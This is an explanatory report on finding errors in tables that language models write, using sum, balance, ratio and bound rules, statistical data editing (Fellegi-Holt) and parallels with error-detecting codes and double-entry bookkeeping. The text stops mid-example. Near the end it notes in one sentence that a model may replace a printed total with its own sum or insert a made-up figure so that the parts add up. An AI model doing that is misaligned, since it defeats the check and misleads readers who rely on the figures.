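# Using arithmetic and accounting rules to check tables produced by language models

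## What are consistency rules, and why use them on a model's figures?

A consistency rule is a condition that correct figures must meet. For example, the parts of a total must add up to it, a company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its equity, and a count of people cannot be negative. Accountants and statistical agencies have long used such rules to find mistakes in figures that people report. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write tables too, and their mistakes are hard to spot by eye because a wrong figure looks like a right one. A reader can use consistency rules to find some of these mistakes without having the correct figures.

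Suppose that a model copies a firm's costs out of a scanned report, and that the reader has only the copy:

| Costs | Thousand euros |
|---|---|
| Personnel | 420 |
| Capital | 85 |
| Transport | 12 |
| Other | 63 |
| Total | 610 |

The four parts add up to 580. Unless the report itself contains a mistake, the model has got at least one figure wrong or left out a row. The discrepancy, the amount by which the figures break the rule, is 30. In this invented case, the report has 42 for transport, and the model read the 4 as a 1. The discrepancy would be the same if capital were really 115, if the true total were 580, or if the model had skipped a row worth 30. So the reader learns that something is wrong and by how much, but not which figure is wrong or whether a row is missing.

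In *TableVision*, Zhou and Snyder (2026) report real cases of both a misread digit and a lost row in old election registers. In a Minnesota register of 1889–90, a typist and a machine both read a broken 42 as 12, but the printed total requires 42. In an Iowa register of 1894, an earlier extraction mistook the Union township line for a heading, so the columns for Delaware County came up short by exactly that township's vote, even though the digits in the table were correct.

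### Kinds of rule

Statistical agencies call a consistency rule an edit rule, or an edit. They apply it to a record, which is a set of figures that belong together, such as one firm's survey return. In this report, a record is one table. *The editing of statistical data* (de Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2011), an overview written at Statistics Netherlands, separates hard rules, which only an error can break, from soft rules, which correct but unusual figures sometimes break.

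Many hard rules are equations, or balance rules. The cost table has to satisfy a sum. Accounting identities are balance rules too: profit equals turnover minus total costs, and *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of how well models verify financial statements, lists the equality of assets with liabilities plus equity among the relationships that must hold. For parts x₁ to xₙ and a total t, the discrepancy is

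d = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − t

and the rule holds when d is zero. In the cost table d is 580 − 610, or −30.

Balance rules become more informative when they overlap. Take two of the examples that de Waal and colleagues give:

Profit = Turnover − Total costs

Total costs = Employee costs + Other costs

A wrong figure for total costs will normally break both equations, whereas a wrong figure for employee costs breaks only the lower one, so the pattern of failures is a clue to which figure is wrong. A table with a single total has one balance rule, while the yearly surveys of business structure that de Waal and colleagues describe have about a hundred variables and thirty or more balance rules.

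Other rules link tables or periods. Net income must be the same wherever a set of accounts reports it, and the cash flow statement must match the change in cash on the balance sheet. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the general problem, in which the same figure appears in several tables of one company document. In a bank statement, the rule links rows, since each balance must equal the previous one plus or minus the transaction. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a made-up example in which an account opens at 2,450,000 rupees, a payment of 125,000 goes out, and the next balance is 2,325,000. If a model drops the minus sign on the payment, the arithmetic fails at that row, so the error is much easier to find than one in a long column with a single total at the foot.

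Bounds limit a single figure. The FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, gives the example that a production quantity must be zero or more. A ratio rule limits one figure relative to another. For example, turnover per employee may not exceed ten times last year's value. That rule is soft, since a firm that dismisses most of its staff could break it with correct figures. Percentages that divide up a whole must add up to 100, apart from rounding. This is a sum whose total is known in advance, so the rule works even on a table that prints no total.

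Bounds and ratios are usually much weaker checks than equations. A transport cost of 12 is positive and plausible for a firm of this size, so only checking the sum reveals that it is wrong.

### What "unsupervised" means here

Checking a table against rules is unsupervised in the sense that nobody has to supply the right figures. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn more than a thousand pages of budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka into data. They had no correct version to compare with the result, so they tested whether the detailed spending lines added up to the totals one level higher in the accounts, and whether totals from two different tables agreed. Their program also printed the location of each failure. On page 3 of the first volume, for example, one total matched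 the sum of its parts in only two of the four year columns.

Checking a table requires knowing the rules beforehand. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, gave the model the hierarchy of Karnataka's accounts in advance. Statistics Canada's *3.4 Processing* lists two other sources of rules for survey data: the layout of the questionnaire, which may tell some respondents to skip a question, and outside records such as tax returns. The checks will flag good tables if a rule is wrong and miss errors that no rule covers.

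Language models can help write these rules. In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) gave two models descriptions of a table's columns and a hundred sample rows, and asked for rules that a program could run. The program tested each rule on the whole table, sent back rows that broke it for revision, and kept only rules that at most 0.5% of the rows violated. On rows held back for testing, arithmetic rules from a single prompt already distinguished valid rows from corrupted ones with at least 96% accuracy. For rules about categories, such as which state a postal code belongs to, testing and revision raised accuracy from 72% to 98% or more.

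But the procedure needs a large table of trustworthy data to test against, which a reader with one doubtful table doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues also warn that passing the test establishes "empirical consistency, not semantic correctness". Two columns may happen to fit an equation that has no reason to hold next year, so a person has to judge whether it should hold.

### Four ways a model comes to write a table

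Which rules are worth applying depends on how the figures got into the table.

A model that copies from a document can misread a digit, drop a sign, shift a column, mistake the unit or omit a row. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen systems on 859 pages of financial documents, checking 9,481 facts that trained annotators had marked. Accuracy on numbers ranged from 53% for a small version of Google's Gemma to almost 99% for the best systems, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6. One text-recognition program, MinerU2.5, also got almost 99% of the numbers right but only 54% of the currency signs and scale words such as "million". Accountants write a loss in brackets, as (1,200), so a copy that drops the brackets turns the loss into a gain.

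If a model gets 99 per cent of figures right and its errors are independent, about four in ten tables of fifty figures will contain at least one error. In practice, errors cluster on difficult pages, so the true share is probably lower.

Structural errors are a separate problem from misread digits. Aggarwal and colleagues list shifted columns and misplaced totals among the common errors in Gemini's output. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine fairly small models with questions about tables supplied as text, which ruled out scanning errors. On one set of questions, between 6% and 46% of the responses cited a wrong cell or missed a row needed for the answer. These rates are approximate because another model counted the errors, and a manual check found it to be about 93% accurate.

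A model that calculates its figures from inputs can get the addition wrong. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two random numbers of up to a hundred digits, and most already made errors at twenty. The errors came mostly from misaligning the two numbers or mishandling a carry where a column summed to 9 or 10. These two faults account for 88% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those of GPT-5. In a sum of whole numbers, a single carrying error leaves a discrepancy of exactly 10, 100 or some higher power of ten, which helps identify it. A version of Gemini that could run code did far better, and its remaining errors came from not running the code or from miscopying the result.

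Long chains of small steps are probably a bigger danger than twenty-digit numbers, which few tables contain. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for the bookkeeping entries and the resulting balance sheet. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheets were right in 6.7% of cases, but when a program added up the same model's entries, 47.3% were right. Four of the six models had gaps of 26 to 41 percentage points between the two methods, so they often produced usable entries but made mistakes when adding them up. A balance rule is well suited to finding such mistakes if the table shows the parts as well as the total.

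A model can also produce figures from its training, without a source document. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that models reproduce some economic values exactly. Other figures are less accurate. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) of the US Federal Reserve asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly statistics going back to the 1940s. Its unemployment and inflation figures were close to the truth, but it missed the sharp swings in economic growth, and its growth figures blended the first official estimate with later revisions. A table built from such blends can fail to add up even though no single figure is far off. Models also invent figures. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025), which tested models on company revenue, Llama 3 70B gave both more correct figures and more invented ones for large companies, so a figure may be wrong even when the company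 is well known.

Researchers sometimes ask language models to invent synthetic data, artificial records that stand in for real ones. For *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote survey answers for imaginary American adults, and the researchers discarded every record with a value out of range. *PersonaLedger* (2026) describes a stricter process for bank transactions. A program checks each transaction the model proposes, updates the balance if the transaction is valid, and otherwise returns a note on what went wrong. Such checks matter because synthetic data can resemble real data and still break arithmetic rules. Zhao and colleagues tested four generators, none of them a language model, on five datasets whose columns were related by equations. In the raw output, 98% to 100% of the rows broke at least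 one equation.

Unlike the other figures, synthetic figures have no true values. The rules can therefore show only that an imaginary household is impossible, not that its figures are inaccurate.

### Two bodies of earlier work

Statistical data editing means finding and correcting errors in survey returns and administrative records. De Waal and colleagues divide automatic editing into three steps. A program detects that a record breaks a rule, decides which figures are wrong (error localization), and replaces them with estimates (imputation). To decide which figures are wrong, agencies mostly follow the Fellegi-Holt principle, which is to change as few figures as possible. They also recognize certain errors by their patterns, such as amounts entered in euros instead of thousands of euros, missing minus signs, and swapped digits. Models make similar errors when they copy figures, which is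 a good reason to try the same methods on their tables. However, an agency can often compare a return with last year's and can telephone the firm, while the reader of a model's table may have only the table.

Research on language models has mostly looked instead at self-consistency, the agreement among a model's answers to the same question. These answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Tumpati and colleagues credit the idea to Wang and colleagues (2023). The hope is that correct answers recur while wrong ones vary. Yang and colleagues drew eight answers to each question and took the most common one. On questions where some but not all of the answers misread the table, this raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 65% to 71%. Checking for agreement requires no knowledge of accounting and works on tables without totals, but it misses mistakes that every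 reader makes, such as the one the typist and the machine both made with the Minnesota 42.

### Recall and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any such check performs. Recall is the share of wrong tables that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct tables that it flags. Suppose that a model copies ten tables, four of them wrongly, and that a check on the totals gives these results:

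| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tables | 3 | 1 |
| Correct tables | 1 | 5 |

Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 1 out of 6, or about 17%. The wrong table that passed might have two column headings swapped, which leaves every sum correct. The correct table that the check flagged might be an accurate copy of a page with a misprinted total.

With these results, three in four flagged tables are actually wrong. That proportion depends on how many of the tables contain errors. If a better model copies a hundred tables and gets only four wrong, a check with the same detection and false-alarm rates flags three wrong tables and sixteen correct ones, so most of its alarms are false. Without an answer key, the reader doesn't know which situation applies.

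## Which errors break a rule, and which leave every rule satisfied?

Correct figures satisfy a balance rule, so any discrepancy comes from errors. If a model overstates one part of a total by 6, the parts add up to 6 more than the total, whether the true part was 80 or 80,000. If the model also understates another part of the same total by 6, the two errors cancel and the rule holds. Errors go undetected when they cancel in every rule the table must satisfy.

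To put this in symbols, list the correct figures in a column x and write each balance rule as a row of numbers in a matrix A. For the sum 120 + 80 + 50 = 250, the figures are x = (120, 80, 50, 250) and the row is (1, 1, 1, −1), because multiplying each figure by its number and adding the results gives zero. All the rules together then read

Ax = 0

The model reports y = x + e, where e holds the error in each figure and is zero wherever the model is right. The discrepancies are

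Ay = A(x + e) = Ax + Ae = Ae

The reader doesn't know the true values x or the errors e, but can calculate Ay from the table's values, y = x + e. Since the balance rules require Ax = 0, Ay equals Ae. An error therefore leaves every balance rule satisfied exactly when Ae = 0. For percentages that must add up to 100, the rule has the form Ax = c, and subtracting c from Ay again leaves Ae.

The same equation appears in other fields. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, treat a reading in a chemical plant as the true flow plus an error, and test the readings against the rule that whatever enters a unit must leave it. Lecture notes from Boston University apply the equation to messages sent over a noisy line, where the result of the check depends only on the corruption.

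### A single total

Here are some ways in which a model might copy the sum 120 + 80 + 50 = 250:

| What the model does | Parts as written | Total as written | Parts minus total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything correctly | 120, 80, 50 | 250 | 0 |
| Misreads one part | 120, 86, 50 | 250 | 6 |
| Misreads the total | 120, 80, 50 | 244 | 6 |
| Makes two offsetting errors | 126, 74, 50 | 250 | 0 |
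| Swaps two parts | 80, 120, 50 | 250 | 0 |
| Overstates a part and the total alike | 120, 86, 50 | 256 | 0 |

One wrong figure always breaks the sum, since there is no second error to cancel it. But the discrepancy doesn't show where the error is, as with the firm's cost table earlier. It also doesn't show how many figures are wrong. *Simultaneous Edit-Imputation for Continuous Microdata* (Kim, Cox and colleagues, 2014) points out that when a rule such as x₁ + x₂ = x₃ fails, any one, any two or all three of the figures may be wrong.

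Tamhane and Mah prove a general version of this. Their test gives two figures the same score if their columns in the matrix of rules are proportional, and in a single sum all columns are proportional because each is either 1 or −1. In their example, a plant unit has two flows in and two flows out. When the only rule is that total inflow equals total outflow, all four readings are equally suspect. With a separate balance for each of three chemical components, two of the four readings stand out as probably wrong.

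Independent misreadings of two parts of a total rarely cancel. If a model misreads one random digit in each of two three-digit parts, the errors cancel only when they fall in the same decimal place and are equal and opposite, which happens about 2% of the time. If the model instead swaps the two parts, the errors always cancel because the sum stays the same.

If the reader allows a margin for rounding, errors that nearly cancel can also go undetected. Plant readings are never exact, so Tamhane and Mah flag only discrepancies too large to be ordinary noise. In their example, the two suspect errors roughly offset each other, and separate tests of the three component balances flagged nothing. A combined test of the three balances did flag the readings, scoring 8.5 against a threshold of 7.8.

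### Rows and columns

A table with totals in both directions is much easier to check:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Row 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

There are six rules here: one for each row, one for each column, and two more because the row totals and the column totals must each add up to 100. If the model writes 26 for 20, row 1 and column 2 are both too high by 6. Only one cell lies in both, so the reader can find the error and subtract 6. Every other single error also leaves a pattern of its own:

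| Single error | Rules that break (parts minus total) |
|---|---|
| Cell: 26 for 20 | Row 1 (+6), column 2 (+6) |
| Row total: 36 for 30 | Row 1 (−6), sum of row totals (+6) |
| Column total: 66 for 60 | Column 2 (−6), sum of column totals (+6) |
| Grand total: 106 for 100 | Sum of row totals (−6), sum of column totals (−6) |

A table that contains an error can satisfy every rule only if at least four figures are wrong. If the totals count as a third row and a third column, each figure lies in one row and one column, each with its own rule. A row's rule fails if only one of its figures is wrong, so there must be a second wrong figure in the same row. These two figures lie in different columns, and each column needs another wrong figure for its rule to hold. Four wrong figures can be enough: if the correct cells are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the model writes 16, 14, 24 and 46, all the printed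 totals still hold. The rules also hold if the model writes 26 instead of 20, 36 for that cell's row total, 66 for its column total and 106 for the grand total.

Correcting the cell is safe only if just one figure in the table is wrong. Suppose instead that every cell is correct, but the model writes 24 for the first row total, 54 for the second column total and 94 for the grand total. The cells in row 1 and in column 2 again add up to 6 more than their stated totals, and the other rules hold. A reader who subtracts 6 from the correct 20 where row 1 and column 2 meet gets a table that satisfies every rule but contains four wrong figures.

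### Error-detecting codes

Communications engineers count errors in the same way. An error-detecting code adds redundant digits to a message so that the receiver can tell whether the line has corrupted it. The simplest kind is a parity bit, an extra 0 or 1 chosen to make the number of ones in a group of bits odd, for example. In a worked problem from MIT OpenCourseWare, nine bits form a three-by-three grid, with a parity bit for each row, each column and the whole message. If one of the nine bits changes, three parity bits must also change to keep the message valid, so any two valid messages differ in at least four places.

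*Coping with Bit Errors using Error Correction Codes* (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2012) shows that if valid messages always differ in at least D places, a receiver can detect any pattern of up to D − 1 errors. Alternatively, a receiver who assumes that there are no more than (D − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, can correct them. A single sum has D = 2, so a reader can detect one error but can't correct it. The two-way table has D = 4, so a reader can detect up to three errors or, assuming there is only one, correct it. Without the grand total, D falls to 3, because a cell, its row total and its column total can then all be wrong by the same amount without breaking a rule.

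Errors in figures can be easier to locate than errors in bits because they can differ in size. Suppose a table has 10 and 20 in row 1 and 30 and 40 in row 2. If the model writes 26 for 20 and 35 for 30, the sums of row 1 and column 2 are off by 6, while those of row 2 and column 1 are off by 5. The reader can find the two wrong cells by matching the sizes. If both errors were 6, all four sums would be off by 6, and the reader could not tell whether the wrong cells were 20 and 30 or 10 and 40. With bits, two errors in different rows and columns are always ambiguous in this way.

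Row and column totals become less adequate as a table grows. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) note in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* that doubling the rows and columns doubles the number of totals but quadruples the number of cells. A ten-by-ten table has a hundred cells but only nineteen independent checks. Errors in four cells at the corners of a rectangle can offset one another and leave every total unchanged. A ten-by-ten table contains 2,025 such rectangles, compared with one in a two-by-two table. Ruling out every hidden error would take as many independent checks as there are cells, which amounts to checking each cell.

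Computer engineers can use row and column sums to detect a faulty entry when a processor multiplies large grids of numbers, as it does when running a language model. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a further sum weighted by position, in which the first figure counts once, the second twice and the third three times. For 120, 80 and 50 the weighted sum is 430. Swapping the first two figures raises it to 470 but leaves the plain sum unchanged. Together, the two sums can also locate a lone error. Writing 86 for 80 raises the plain sum by 6 and the weighted sum by 12, and dividing 12 by 6 gives 2, which means the second figure is wrong. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) uses extra weighted sums to correct several wrong entries at once. Published tables don't normally include weighted totals, so a reader checking a copy has only the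 plain ones.

### Double-entry bookkeeping

Accountants who keep double-entry books record every transaction in two accounts, which builds a code of this kind into the records. In *Double Entry Bookkeeping and Error Correction*, Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (1996) begin by noting that the familiar test, whether the balance sheet balances, cannot show which account is wrong and misses two errors that offset each other.

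In one example, a firm sells stock for 100, buys equipment for 80, earns 30 in cash and records depreciation of 20. Cash should therefore be 100 − 80 + 30 = 50, and equipment, before depreciation, should be 80. If the accounts show 40 and 90 instead, the balance sheet still balances, but recalculating each account from the list of transactions shows that cash is 10 too low and equipment 10 too high.

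Arya and colleagues prove that comparing accounts with transactions will reveal any two errors, and will locate a single error if the reader knows there is only one. Otherwise the source can be ambiguous. In the example, either one wrong transaction (an equipment purchase of 90 recorded as 80) or two wrong accounts could explain the figures. Three errors can go undetected. For instance, if a credit sale, the sales account and the amount owed by customers are all overstated by 10, the accounts still agree with the transactions.

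More detail makes errors easier to locate. Arya and colleagues give a second example with twelve transactions, in which cash sales, the sale of stock and the payment of dividends all affected the same two accounts. An error of 200 in cash sales could not be distinguished from an error in either of the others until they added separate accounts for stock and dividends. Subtotals in a table help locate errors in the same way.

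Some omissions don't change any account balance. The textbook chapter *accounting as a communication channel* (2018) shows mathematically that part of the information about transactions is lost when accountants condense them into financial statements. For example, if an amount of 10 moves from one account to a second, then to a third and back to the first, every balance ends where it began. No check on the balances can show whether a model left out those three transfers.

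### Errors that no sum reveals

Some mistakes satisfy the sums however many totals a table has. Suppose again that the correct figures are 120 + 80 + 50 = 250:

| Mistake | Table as written | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything multiplied by 1,000 | 120,000 + 80,000 + 50,000 = 250,000 | One figure known from elsewhere |
| Wrong year or firm throughout | 110 + 85 + 45 = 240 | A figure for the right year or firm |
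| Right numbers under wrong labels | 80 + 120 + 50 = 250 | A separate source for one of the parts |
| A row missing from parts and total | 120 + 80 = 200 | A total from elsewhere, or a list of expected rows |

The errors in the first two rows still satisfy Ax = 0. Multiplying every figure by 1,000 leaves the result at zero, and a correct table for another year or firm satisfies the same rules. Even a blend of two years passes if the model mixes every figure in the same proportion.

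Models often make mistakes of these kinds with single figures. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small open models for figures from American company filings and required each answer to include a page number and an exact quotation containing the figure. A program checked the quotations, and 944 of the models' 10,000 answers passed even though the figure was wrong. Of these, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale or in the wrong unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and the remaining 13% were for the wrong item.

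Nandula's check didn't use arithmetic, and each question asked for one figure, so these percentages don't carry over to tables. Whether arithmetic can catch a mistake in a table depends on whether the model repeats it in every row. When asked for one of Bank of America's cash flow items, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, took −2,874 from the wrong column instead of the correct 3,145. In a table where the rest of the column was correct, that mistake would put the sum off by 6,019. If the model had copied the whole wrong column, including the total, the figures would still add up.

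Asking a model for a table can itself cause it to use figures from the wrong column. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, gave models full company statements and asked for either one indicator or a table of several indicators and periods. Some models that calculated an indicator correctly on its own used figures from a neighbouring column when filling in a table. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, tested seventeen models on questions about company filings. Accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions that followed one company over several years, and 14.4% lower on questions that compared companies, than on questions about a single document. They link the decline partly to answers that mixed up years or firms. Neither experiment measured how often a whole table came from the wrong year, so the share of such errors that checking sums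 would miss is unknown.

Statistical agencies accept a similar risk of missing errors that break no rule. Kim and colleagues treat a survey return as correct if it passes every rule, and say that the automatic systems of the US Census Bureau, Statistics Canada and Statistics Netherlands do the same.

### Bounds, ratios and outside figures

The rule that a figure cannot be negative adds very little, and all four wrong tables above satisfy it. An error breaks the rule only if it lowers a figure by more than the figure's value. Misreading 80 as 8 or 800 doesn't do that, and no misread digit can make a positive figure negative. The rule mainly catches stray minus signs and incorrect subtractions. It cannot catch a copy that drops the brackets around a loss, because it doesn't apply to profits, which may be positive or negative.

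Ratio rules can reveal some mistakes that sums miss. Kim and colleagues give the example of a rule that a firm's annual wages divided by its number of employees must lie between $1,000 and $1,000,000. If a firm pays $40,000 per employee and a model multiplies the wage bill by 1,000, the ratio becomes $40 million, which breaks the rule. These bounds always catch an error of that size, because the upper limit is 1,000 times the lower one. But if the model adds a single zero to the wage bill, the ratio is $400,000 and the figure passes. Narrower bounds would catch more errors but also flag more firms whose figures are unusual but correct.

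The choice of ratio matters as much as the width of the bounds. The rule above works because wages are in dollars and employees are a count, so a mistake about the unit of money changes only the wages. If the model multiplies both profit and turnover by 1,000, profit divided by turnover stays the same, and bounds on that ratio miss the error. A ratio within one table also seldom reveals that the figures come from the wrong year, because a firm's ratios tend to change slowly.

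Figures from outside the table can reveal errors that the table's own rules miss. If the total on a tax return is 250, a table that gives 250,000 is wrong, and so is one that leaves out a row and gives 200. The outside figure adds a rule that the total must equal a known nonzero number, so multiplying the whole table by 1,000 breaks that rule. Similarly, last year's closing cash balance must equal this year's opening balance, so a table copied from the wrong year will normally fail the comparison. These comparisons don't reveal swapped labels unless the outside figure is for one of the swapped parts.

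### Where the total comes from

A total can test the parts only if it comes from a source independent of them. Suppose a model misreads 80 as 86, adds up its own parts and reports a total of 256. The discrepancy is zero, as it would be for any other parts the model added correctly. The rule then tests only the model's addition, and if a program does the adding, it doesn't test even that. Tumpati and colleagues used a program to add up the models' bookkeeping entries, so the matching sums were no evidence that the entries were correct.

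Error-detecting codes depend on the same condition. The sender calculates the parity bits before sending the message. If the receiver calculated them from the message as it arrived, they would always match, even if the message contained errors.

Missing figures also weaken the rules. In a chemical plant, some flows have no meter, and engineers have to calculate them from the balances, which leaves less information for checking the measured flows. Tamhane and Mah describe a network with ten balances, ten measured flows and six unmeasured ones. Only five checks remain, and one of the measured flows appears in none of them, so they cannot detect an error in it. A total that the model calculated is like an unmetered flow, in that it provides no independent check on the figures it was calculated from.

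The value of double-entry bookkeeping also comes from keeping the entries independent. The blog post *Double-entry bookkeeping* relays the explanation that the check makes sense in a large company where a different person keeps each ledger. If one clerk makes both entries and misunderstands an invoice, the clerk can enter the same wrong amount in both accounts, and the books will still balance.

The total printed under a column is a good check on misread digits, because the model has to read it separately. It is less useful for detecting that the model chose the wrong column, because a model that copies last year's parts will probably copy last year's total as well. Totals from different tables, like those Aggarwal and colleagues compared in Karnataka's budget, are a better check on that error. But one model read all the tables, so if it misread the unit in the same way each time, the totals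 would still agree.

It is therefore safer to have the model copy the printed total and let a separate program add up the parts and compare. Even then, the model may replace the printed total with its own sum or insert a made-up figure so that the parts add up to the total. When a model writes a table from memory, there is no printed total to copy, so an independent check requires a figure from another source.

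## How do statistical agencies find the wrong figure in an inconsistent record?

When a sum doesn't add up, any figure in it could be wrong. Statistical agencies face this problem in thousands of survey returns at a time. Most of their automatic systems follow the Fellegi-Holt principle, which comes from Fellegi and Holt's 1976 article *A Systematic Approach to Automatic Edit and Imputation*. The United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) reprints the article in full.

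Fellegi and Holt thought an agency should go back to the questionnaire or the respondent whenever it could. When it couldn't, clerks or programs corrected the figures using rules that experts often wrote separately from the consistency rules. A correction could therefore break a consistency rule that the record had satisfied, and the record would need another round of checks and corrections.

Fellegi and Holt derived the corrections from the consistency rules. The program changes as few figures as possible to satisfy every rule, which keeps most of what the respondent reported. They also argued that if errors are "comparatively rare", the smallest set of changes is more likely to identify the figures that are wrong. That argument depends on how errors arise, so it may hold for a survey return but fail for a table written by a language model.

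### An example with three figures

Suppose that a firm reports turnover of 100, costs of 60,000 and profit of 40,000, and that the agency has four rules:

turnover = costs + profit

profit ≤ 0.5 × turnover

profit ≥ −0.1 × turnover

turnover ≥ 0

The record breaks the equation, because costs and profit add up to 100,000. It also breaks the upper limit on profit, which is 50 for a turnover of 100. Here is what happens if the agency changes one figure and leaves the other two alone:

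| Figure changed | Value the equation requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 100,000 | Every rule holds |
| Costs | −39,900 | Profit of 40,000 is still above its limit of 50 |
| Profit | −59,900 | Profit is now below its limit of −10 |

Turnover is the only figure that can be changed on its own to make the record consistent, so the Fellegi-Holt principle selects it as the figure to change. The firm probably gave its turnover in thousands of euros and the other two amounts in euros.

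### Implied rules

Trying every combination of figures is easy when there are three, but a hundred figures form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. Looking for a figure that appears in every broken rule is quicker, but in the example this gives two candidates, turnover and profit. Both appear in the broken equation and the broken upper limit, yet changing profit alone doesn't make the record consistent.

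An implied rule, meaning one that follows from the stated rules, removes the ambiguity. According to the equation, profit is turnover minus costs. Substituting this into the lower limit on profit gives

turnover − costs ≥ −0.1 × turnover

costs ≤ 1.1 × turnover

Costs of 60,000 are far above 110, so the record also breaks this rule, which does not include profit. Turnover is the only figure that appears in all three broken rules.

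Fellegi and Holt prove that once the list includes all the implied rules that matter, an agency can make the whole record consistent by changing only the figures in any set that includes at least one figure from every broken rule. To find the smallest repair, the agency therefore looks for the smallest such set.

The same logic works for answers that are not numbers. In one of their examples, a return describes someone under 15 who is married and is the spouse of the head of the household. People under 15 must be single, and the head's spouse must be married. The return breaks only the first of these rules, but changing "married" to "single" would break the second. Together the two rules imply that nobody under 15 can be the head's spouse. Age appears in both this implied rule and the broken one, and raising it to 15 or more repairs the return.

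*Extending the Fellegi-Holt Model of Statistical Data Editing* (2002), from the US Census Bureau, notes that a program can locate errors quickly if it has generated the implied rules beforehand. But in some cases there are more than 10³⁰ distinct patterns of rules, too many to generate.

### Eliminating a figure

A program can avoid the full list by deriving only the implied rules it needs for one record. To test whether a new turnover alone could repair the example, it eliminates turnover from the rules by writing costs + profit in its place:

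profit ≤ costs

profit ≥ −costs ÷ 11

costs + profit ≥ 0

Costs of 60,000 and profit of 40,000 satisfy all three rules that remain after the program eliminates turnover, so some value of turnover must fit both figures. If the program eliminates profit instead, the remaining rules include costs ≤ 1.1 × turnover. The record breaks this rule, so changing profit alone cannot make the record consistent.

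When no equation contains the figure, the program has to combine inequalities. Scholtus (2016), in *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, describes the standard technique, called Fourier-Motzkin elimination. It pairs each lower limit on a figure with each upper limit on the same figure. In the example, profit must lie between −0.1 × turnover and 0.5 × turnover. Such a profit exists only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one:

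−0.1 × turnover ≤ 0.5 × turnover

This is true exactly when turnover is zero or more. The fourth rule therefore follows from the two limits on profit, and the agency could drop it without accepting any additional records. Elimination can also make the list much longer. Ten lower and ten upper limits produce a hundred new inequalities, which the program may have to combine again to eliminate the next figure.

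### The optimization problem

Agencies can also hand the search to general-purpose optimization software. Daalmans and Scholtus (2018), in *A MIP approach for a generalised data editing problem*, a study from Statistics Netherlands, set out the problem in this form. Let pᵢ be the reported value of figure i and xᵢ its value after correction. A yes/no variable δᵢ equals 1 if the program may change the figure and 0 if it must keep it. The program then has to

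minimize w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

so that x₁ to xₙ satisfy every rule, and for each figure

pᵢ − Mδᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ pᵢ + Mδᵢ

Here M is a number much larger than any figure in the record. When δᵢ is 0, both limits equal pᵢ, so the figure cannot change. When δᵢ is 1, the figure can rise or fall by up to M. If M were only 10,000, the software could not raise turnover from 100 to 100,000 and would miss the right repair.

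The number wᵢ is a reliability weight, which is higher for figures that the agency trusts more. If every weight is 1, changing turnover has a total weight of 1, and changing both costs and profit has a total of 2. Suppose the turnover of 100 agrees with the firm's tax return, so the agency gives it a weight of 3. Changing costs and profit then has the lower total weight. Costs of 60 and profit of 40 would satisfy the rules, but so would 90 and 10. The agency chooses between these values later, at the imputation step.

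This is a mixed-integer program because the corrected figures can be any numbers while the yes/no variables must be 0 or 1. A solver typically starts with a much easier problem, in which the yes/no variables can take fractions. The solution gives a lower bound on the quantity being minimized, and no real repair can have a value below it. The solver then fixes the variables at 0 or 1 one at a time, and abandons a line of search when its lower bound is at least as high as the value of a repair already found.

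The approach described so far treats every rule as hard. Scholtus notes in *An error localisation problem with hard and soft edits* that human editors don't, which is one reason their corrections differ from a program's.

### Errors with a recognizable cause

Before searching for the smallest repair, agencies look for systematic errors, which many respondents make for the same reason. Scholtus explains in *Algorithms for Correcting Sign Errors and Rounding Errors in Business Survey Data* (2011) that a firm that reports in euros instead of thousands of euros gets every amount wrong but breaks few rules, so the smallest repair would leave most of the errors in place. A program that recognizes the cause can restore the true values, whereas the Fellegi-Holt principle guarantees only consistent ones. Removing these errors first also makes the remaining search easier, which matters because the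 software for the Dutch business survey usually could not handle records in which more than about 15 figures had to change.

In 2011, Statistics Netherlands already corrected three such errors automatically:

| Error | How the program finds it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Euros instead of thousands of euros | Turnover is far from the figure in the tax register, or turnover per employee is far from last year's median | Divide every amount by 1,000 |
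| Unnecessary minus sign | A cost is negative although the form already subtracts it | Remove the sign |
| Missing total | The parts are there but the total is blank | Add up the parts |

Scholtus added a search for missing minus signs and for revenues and costs that a firm has entered in each other's place. One of his examples is this profit and loss account:
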